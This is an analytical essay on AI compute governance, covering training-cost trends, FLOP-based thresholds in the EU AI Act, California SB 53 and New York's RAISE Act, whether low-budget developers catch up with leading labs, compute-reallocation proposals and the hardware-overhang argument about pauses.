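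The researchers who use AI most already spend more than an individual could afford. Among OpenAI's researchers, daily spending on coding agents by the top tenth of users rose from about $1,000 at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. At that rate, a $10,000 budget would last less than a day and a half. If such spending is what speeds up research, large companies will benefit first, even when the experiments are small.

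Price thresholds cannot settle the remaining disagreements. Patel expects AI to repeat in AI research what it did in mathematics, because both fields give clear signals of success, such as a valid proof or a better score on unseen text. One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that choosing the right measure is most of the work in research. This disagreement is about the nature of research, and cheaper computing would not resolve it. Nor would it resolve how soon robots will handle ordinary physical work, which may depend more on data than on chips.

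Affordability thresholds are much more useful for predicting when developments will follow a breakthrough than for predicting the breakthrough itself. A training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $260 million at October 2026 rental prices. If hardware improved 1.3-fold a year, the same run would cost $100,000 in about 2056. If algorithms also improved threefold a year for small developers, they could get the same result for $100,000 by about 2032, or by about 2035 at the slower 1.9-fold rate.

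## What the evidence means for governing compute

California's AI safety law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A training run of that size cost about $260 million in October 2026. If someone could train an equally capable model for $100,000 by 2032, they would be using far less compute, so the law would not apply to them. How much this matters depends on who first produces a dangerous ability and how soon others can copy it.

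### Why regulators count operations

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but compute requires physical chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Authorities can detect a large training run because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a buyer. The amount of compute is easy to measure, so a law can state it as a number. And a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips, so rules for those companies affect almost everyone.

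These advantages mostly disappear for small projects. Four gaming cards in a spare room use about as much electricity as a portable heater, and shops sell them to anyone.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers who train models above its compute threshold to report serious safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold as California's law.

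| Law | Training compute | Cost of such a run, October 2026 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | $26 million | Applies; the Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $260 million | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | $260 million | Signed; due to take effect in January 2027 |

None of these laws is a compute cap. A company may train as large a model as it likes if it meets the requirements.

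The higher line already excludes some leading models, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that relying on this line alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic supported SB 53 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the line to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

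### How a fixed threshold ages

The formula used to date McCluskey's and Cotra's thresholds also gives the time until an individual could afford to train today's systems. The table uses hardware gains of 1.3-fold a year and a fixed budget of $10,000.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | System that costs $10 million today | System that takes 10^26 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 years | 39 years |
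| 1.9-fold | 7.6 years | 11 years |
| Threefold | 5.1 years | 7.5 years |
| Sixfold | 3.4 years | 4.9 years |

The common estimate of the gain is threefold, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts it at about sixfold. Forethought roughly estimates a 1.9-fold rate for people who keep training small models.

These dates assume that both rates stay constant, that chips get cheaper for small buyers as well as large ones, and that companies' better methods become public. The price rises of 2026 broke the second assumption, at least for a while, and leading companies now keep many of their methods secret. The calculation also covers only the final training run and assumes that the buyer can get suitable data. Many methods help small runs less than large ones, so the dates in the faster rows are closer to the earliest plausible dates than to a forecast.

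Improvements in algorithms are enough to make a legal threshold stated in FLOP outdated. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 10^25 FLOP can do what took 10^26 about two years earlier. At sixfold yearly gains, this takes only 15 months. At the threefold rate, lowering California's threshold tenfold, as Anthropic proposes, would make up for about two years of progress. To keep covering the same abilities, legislators would have to cut the threshold to a third of its value every year.

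Falling hardware prices cause the opposite problem, because more companies can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million in five years and $1.9 million in ten. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this objection to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written with a 10^25 FLOP threshold, saying it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The price trend supports that prediction, but a revenue test like California's would exempt most start-ups. Lawfare notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

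Individuals will stay below the same threshold for much longer. At October 2026 prices, $100,000 buys about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/260 of the EU's threshold. If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year, that budget would take 21 years to reach the threshold. But if algorithms also improve threefold a year, then in about four years the same budget could pay for a model as good as today's 10^25-FLOP models.

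Legislators partly anticipated the need to update these rules. The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law, and California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's frontier AI law every year from 2027.

### How quickly frontier abilities spread

Most people who want a powerful model will download one instead of training it, so the price of running models also matters. *The Price of Progress* tracked the price of reaching a given score on benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from April 2024 to October 2025. Prices fell five- to tenfold a year overall, but 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The newest abilities, which regulators worry about most, were therefore getting cheaper fastest.

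Some of the fall in price came from competition between sellers. To separate this from technical progress, the study looked only at models with downloadable weights, which any company can run and sell. It then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining gain, about threefold a year, is its estimate of the effect of better algorithms. That estimate is based on less than two years of prices.

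Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best downloadable models that fit on one RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, matched the scores of the world's best models from about six to twelve months earlier. The card has since more than doubled in price, to at least $5,000, but it still fits a $10,000 budget. Benchmark scores probably overstate somewhat what small models can do, since developers can tune a model for a well-known test.

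The lag is similar for downloadable models of any size. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that cheaper downloadable models have often matched expensive private ones in less than a year.

A training threshold can apply to the company that publishes a model's weights, but it has little effect on the people who download them. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's reasoning stage, which turned an ordinary language model into R1, made up less than 5% of the combined cost. Someone who added a similar ability to a downloaded model would use far less than the one-third threshold.

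These lags support the claim that cheap compute spreads abilities, but not the claim that it produces new ones.

### Do $1,000 models catch up?

Researchers disagree about whether the leaders' advantage lasts. Pilz and colleagues expect it to, because the gains that let small developers match an old result also let the largest investors do better. They call the first the access effect and the second the performance effect. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already drawn this distinction for methods that need less data, and they took it from there.

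Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach the opposite conclusion. They compare a leader, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit equally from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Their measure is loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

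*L* = 1.7 + 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155),

where *C* is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. No amount of compute can push the loss below 1.7, so the table shows how far each developer is above that floor.

| Years after both spend $1,000 | Leader's budget | $1,000 model's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
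| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps growing. By year 20 the leader would be spending roughly what the world economy produces in a year. That is impossible, but slower spending by the leader would only help the small developer. The timing of the peak is much less certain than the pattern of growth followed by decline. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the gap peaks after about ten years.

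The dispute is about whether extra ability stops adding value at some point. In year ten, the leader's loss above the floor is a seventh of the small developer's, even though the gap in loss has shrunk to less than half its peak. If errors fall in proportion to loss above the floor, the small developer's model makes seven mistakes for every one the leader's makes. Someone who needs an occasional answer may hardly notice the difference, but it will constantly affect anyone who wants an AI agent to complete a thousand steps without a mistake.

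*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which shares three of its five authors with the earlier *Meek Models*, makes that paper's conclusion conditional. Fogelson and colleagues prove that a small developer eventually catches up on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without a limit, the small developer catches up only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The length of task that an AI system can finish has no obvious limit and has grown much faster than that.

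In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a phone is enough for anyone who wants to beat human players. But a larger computer still helps someone who wants to beat the best chess program.

Loss may also be the wrong measure for current AI systems. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result applies when models learn from practice or from AI-generated text instead of a fixed body of human writing. Figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) support this doubt. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss after the first stage of training, yet their scores on Anthropic's index of abilities rose from 130 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

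Evidence from real models partly supports *Meek Models*, more clearly for the cost of using capable models than for the cost of training them. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best scores on a broad knowledge test. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow.

What the evidence means for regulators depends on the type of harm. Some harms need only a fixed level of ability, such as guiding a novice through the main steps of making a weapon. Once small developers reach that level, the leading companies' advantage hardly matters, so restricting compute only delays the danger. In a contest such as cyberattack against cyberdefence, being ahead does matter, and Pilz and colleagues' account is more useful. Their account also implies that large developers will usually discover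 a dangerous ability first, which gives governments some time to prepare before it spreads. Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window".

### Rules for small projects and rules for large ones

If cheap access to compute causes capability jumps, current thresholds are far too high to cover the training runs behind them. AlexNet's sixty or seventy training runs together took about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/300,000 of the EU's threshold. A regulator trying to prevent a jump like that would have to control small clusters or the research itself.

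In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a draft treaty that would restrict both compute and research into more efficient ways to train AI. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require supervision of those above 10^22. Anyone with chips equal to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s cost about $416,000 at 2025 prices, so the rule on clusters would not apply to anyone who bought chips with one of the three test budgets. Supervision of runs would start lower, at about $26,000. But neither threshold would have affected AlexNet or the Transformer, and Barnett's catalogue suggests that about half of recent methods fit on eight H100s. If individuals are the source of the jumps, governance would therefore have to depend mostly on the restriction on research. That restriction is also the hardest part to enforce, because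 ideas have none of the properties that make chips easy to govern.

If the largest budgets cause capability jumps, governments can concentrate on a handful of companies. The evidence since 2020 favours this approach for general-purpose systems, because none of the leading ones were within an individual's budget. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development.

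Governing compute works less well for narrow systems. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised models may be dangerous even if they need little compute, and many notable scientific models of 2022 cost less than $10,000 to train. Rules for the largest developers would miss a small model that could help design a pathogen. If data or ideas limit progress, as the other-causes explanation holds, regulators would have to watch those instead. Gundlach and colleagues suggest data, algorithms and research breakthroughs as possible targets, but they do not explain how a government could control them.

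Even for the largest companies, the size of a single training run may be the wrong thing to regulate. These companies also use compute for experiments, which may explain their lead better than the final training run does. Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute accounts for much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and that this is a reason to favour rules that limit research compute.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to slow AI progress without switching off any chips. Companies would record what they use their GPUs for, then move some GPUs from improving AI to serving customers. In one example, the share used for improving AI falls from 66% to 20%. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, with labour unchanged, the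 reduction in the example would slow progress to about 58% of its earlier rate.

The records are hard to check because a company could label an experiment as customer service. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand serious cheating, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. Auditors could check a few large companies this way, but not thousands of small laboratories.

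Regulators could also set limits on what models can do. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a chosen level of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested shared limits based partly on loss. Kaplan considers loss useful for research but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One drawback, Radar Digital reports, is that companies might respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own safety risks. Limits on ability do not become outdated as algorithms improve, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. A compute threshold is therefore still useful for identifying early which models need testing.

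### Open research and public compute

If AI capabilities jump when individual researchers can afford the necessary compute, a law covering every project that could produce a jump would also cover much ordinary science. Researchers would need permission for experiments that now take a few days on a laboratory's own machines, and inspectors would see private data and unpublished ideas. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power and threats to privacy among the main risks of governing compute, and they recommend excluding small-scale computing.

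The MIRI draft would not restrict most academic hardware, since a typical university researcher can use about four GPUs. Its restrictions on research would affect academic work much more. AdamW and the Transformer both came from experiments that cost less than $10,000, and both made training more efficient. Rules that stopped such work would first affect the universities that publish their methods, and eventually large companies.

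Outside researchers also check companies' claims, and that is becoming expensive. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of reaching any given benchmark score has fallen, but the cost of running a benchmark has stayed level or risen because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Testing one model's programming ability can cost thousands of dollars. A laboratory comparing ten models on several tests could spend $100,000 without training anything.

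Governments can reduce this problem by paying for shared machines, as the United States does through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The case for such a programme is strong under any of the three explanations. If cheap access leads to breakthroughs, NAIRR gives more people a chance to make one. If breakthroughs depend on large budgets, it lets people outside the richest companies test and reproduce results, although they cannot compete at the frontier. The $35 million award for NAIRR's new operating centre would pay for only about an eighth of one 10^26-FLOP training run, even if all of it went on renting GPUs. If a lack of data or ideas limits progress, grants of computing time can support people who work on those.

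Public compute also conflicts with some safety policies. A government that believed cheap access caused dangerous capability jumps would be paying for the experiments it was trying to restrict. It could reduce the conflict by reserving some of the machines for safety research and independent testing. Applicants also have to describe what they plan to do, so the government learns more about their work than it would if they used private GPUs.

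### Does a pause store up a larger jump?

Some people oppose a pause in AI development because chips would keep getting cheaper while nobody used them for larger models. When the pause ended, companies could use all that unused compute, often called a hardware overhang, at once and produce a sudden jump in capabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), which favours starting sooner partly because there would be less spare compute.

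The best precedent is AlexNet, which came about four years after suitable gaming cards went on sale. After AlexNet, the field could advance quickly on existing hardware.

The size of the effect depends on what keeps growing during the pause. The table compares the growth that accumulates during the pause with the normal growth in training compute for frontier language models, which has been about fivefold a year.

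| What continues during a five-year pause | Possible increase in the largest run afterwards | Normal growth this equals |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, at 1.3-fold a year | 3.7-fold | 10 months |
| Computing per dollar, and budgets at 2.4-fold a year | 296-fold | 3.5 years |

Cheaper chips alone would store up less than a year of normal growth during a pause. The larger jump requires companies to become willing to spend 80 times as much on one run while the pause prevents them from doing so. Investors might keep that much money ready through a short pause with a fixed end date, but that seems unlikely for a long one. Chipmakers would also have less reason to develop and build new AI chips if their largest customers could not use them for bigger models.

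Even a full overhang would only bring AI back to about where it would have been without the pause. The danger is that the jump would be sudden, leaving people less time to notice problems at each stage. Regulators could avoid this by raising the cap on training runs in steps. If they let the largest run grow fivefold a year, development would resume at its old pace however much unused compute had built up. They would have to keep enforcing the cap after the pause, when companies would gain the most by breaking it.

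Pausing only large training runs would probably lower GPU rents at first, because companies would need fewer GPUs for training, and individuals could then afford more experiments. If the cheap-access explanation is right, the pause could make the next capability jump come sooner. Moving GPUs to customer service, as Dean and Larsen propose, would keep them in use, but a company could return them to research as soon as the rule ended.

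Amodei rejects a general pause for other reasons. He thinks that a pause might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that people would lose large benefits, and that companies can build AI safely if they slow down enough.

Algorithms are a bigger problem for long pauses than cheap chips are. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* proposes international control of AI development. According to backslashN, the plan would make new algorithms public, on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its recent models used less than 10^26 FLOP weakens that assumption. A commenter on backslashN's post concludes that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

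Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, is less worried, because the most dangerous abilities may still need much larger training runs. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that methods discovered since then could cut this to 10^26. A run of that size would still cost about $260 million, which is hard to hide.

How long this protection lasts depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, could do about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at 30% of their peak speed, or about 1/670 of a 10^26-FLOP run. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, such a cluster could match today's 10^26-FLOP models in about six years. It would take less than four years if they improved sixfold a year, and about 25 if the pause slowed progress to 1.3-fold a year.
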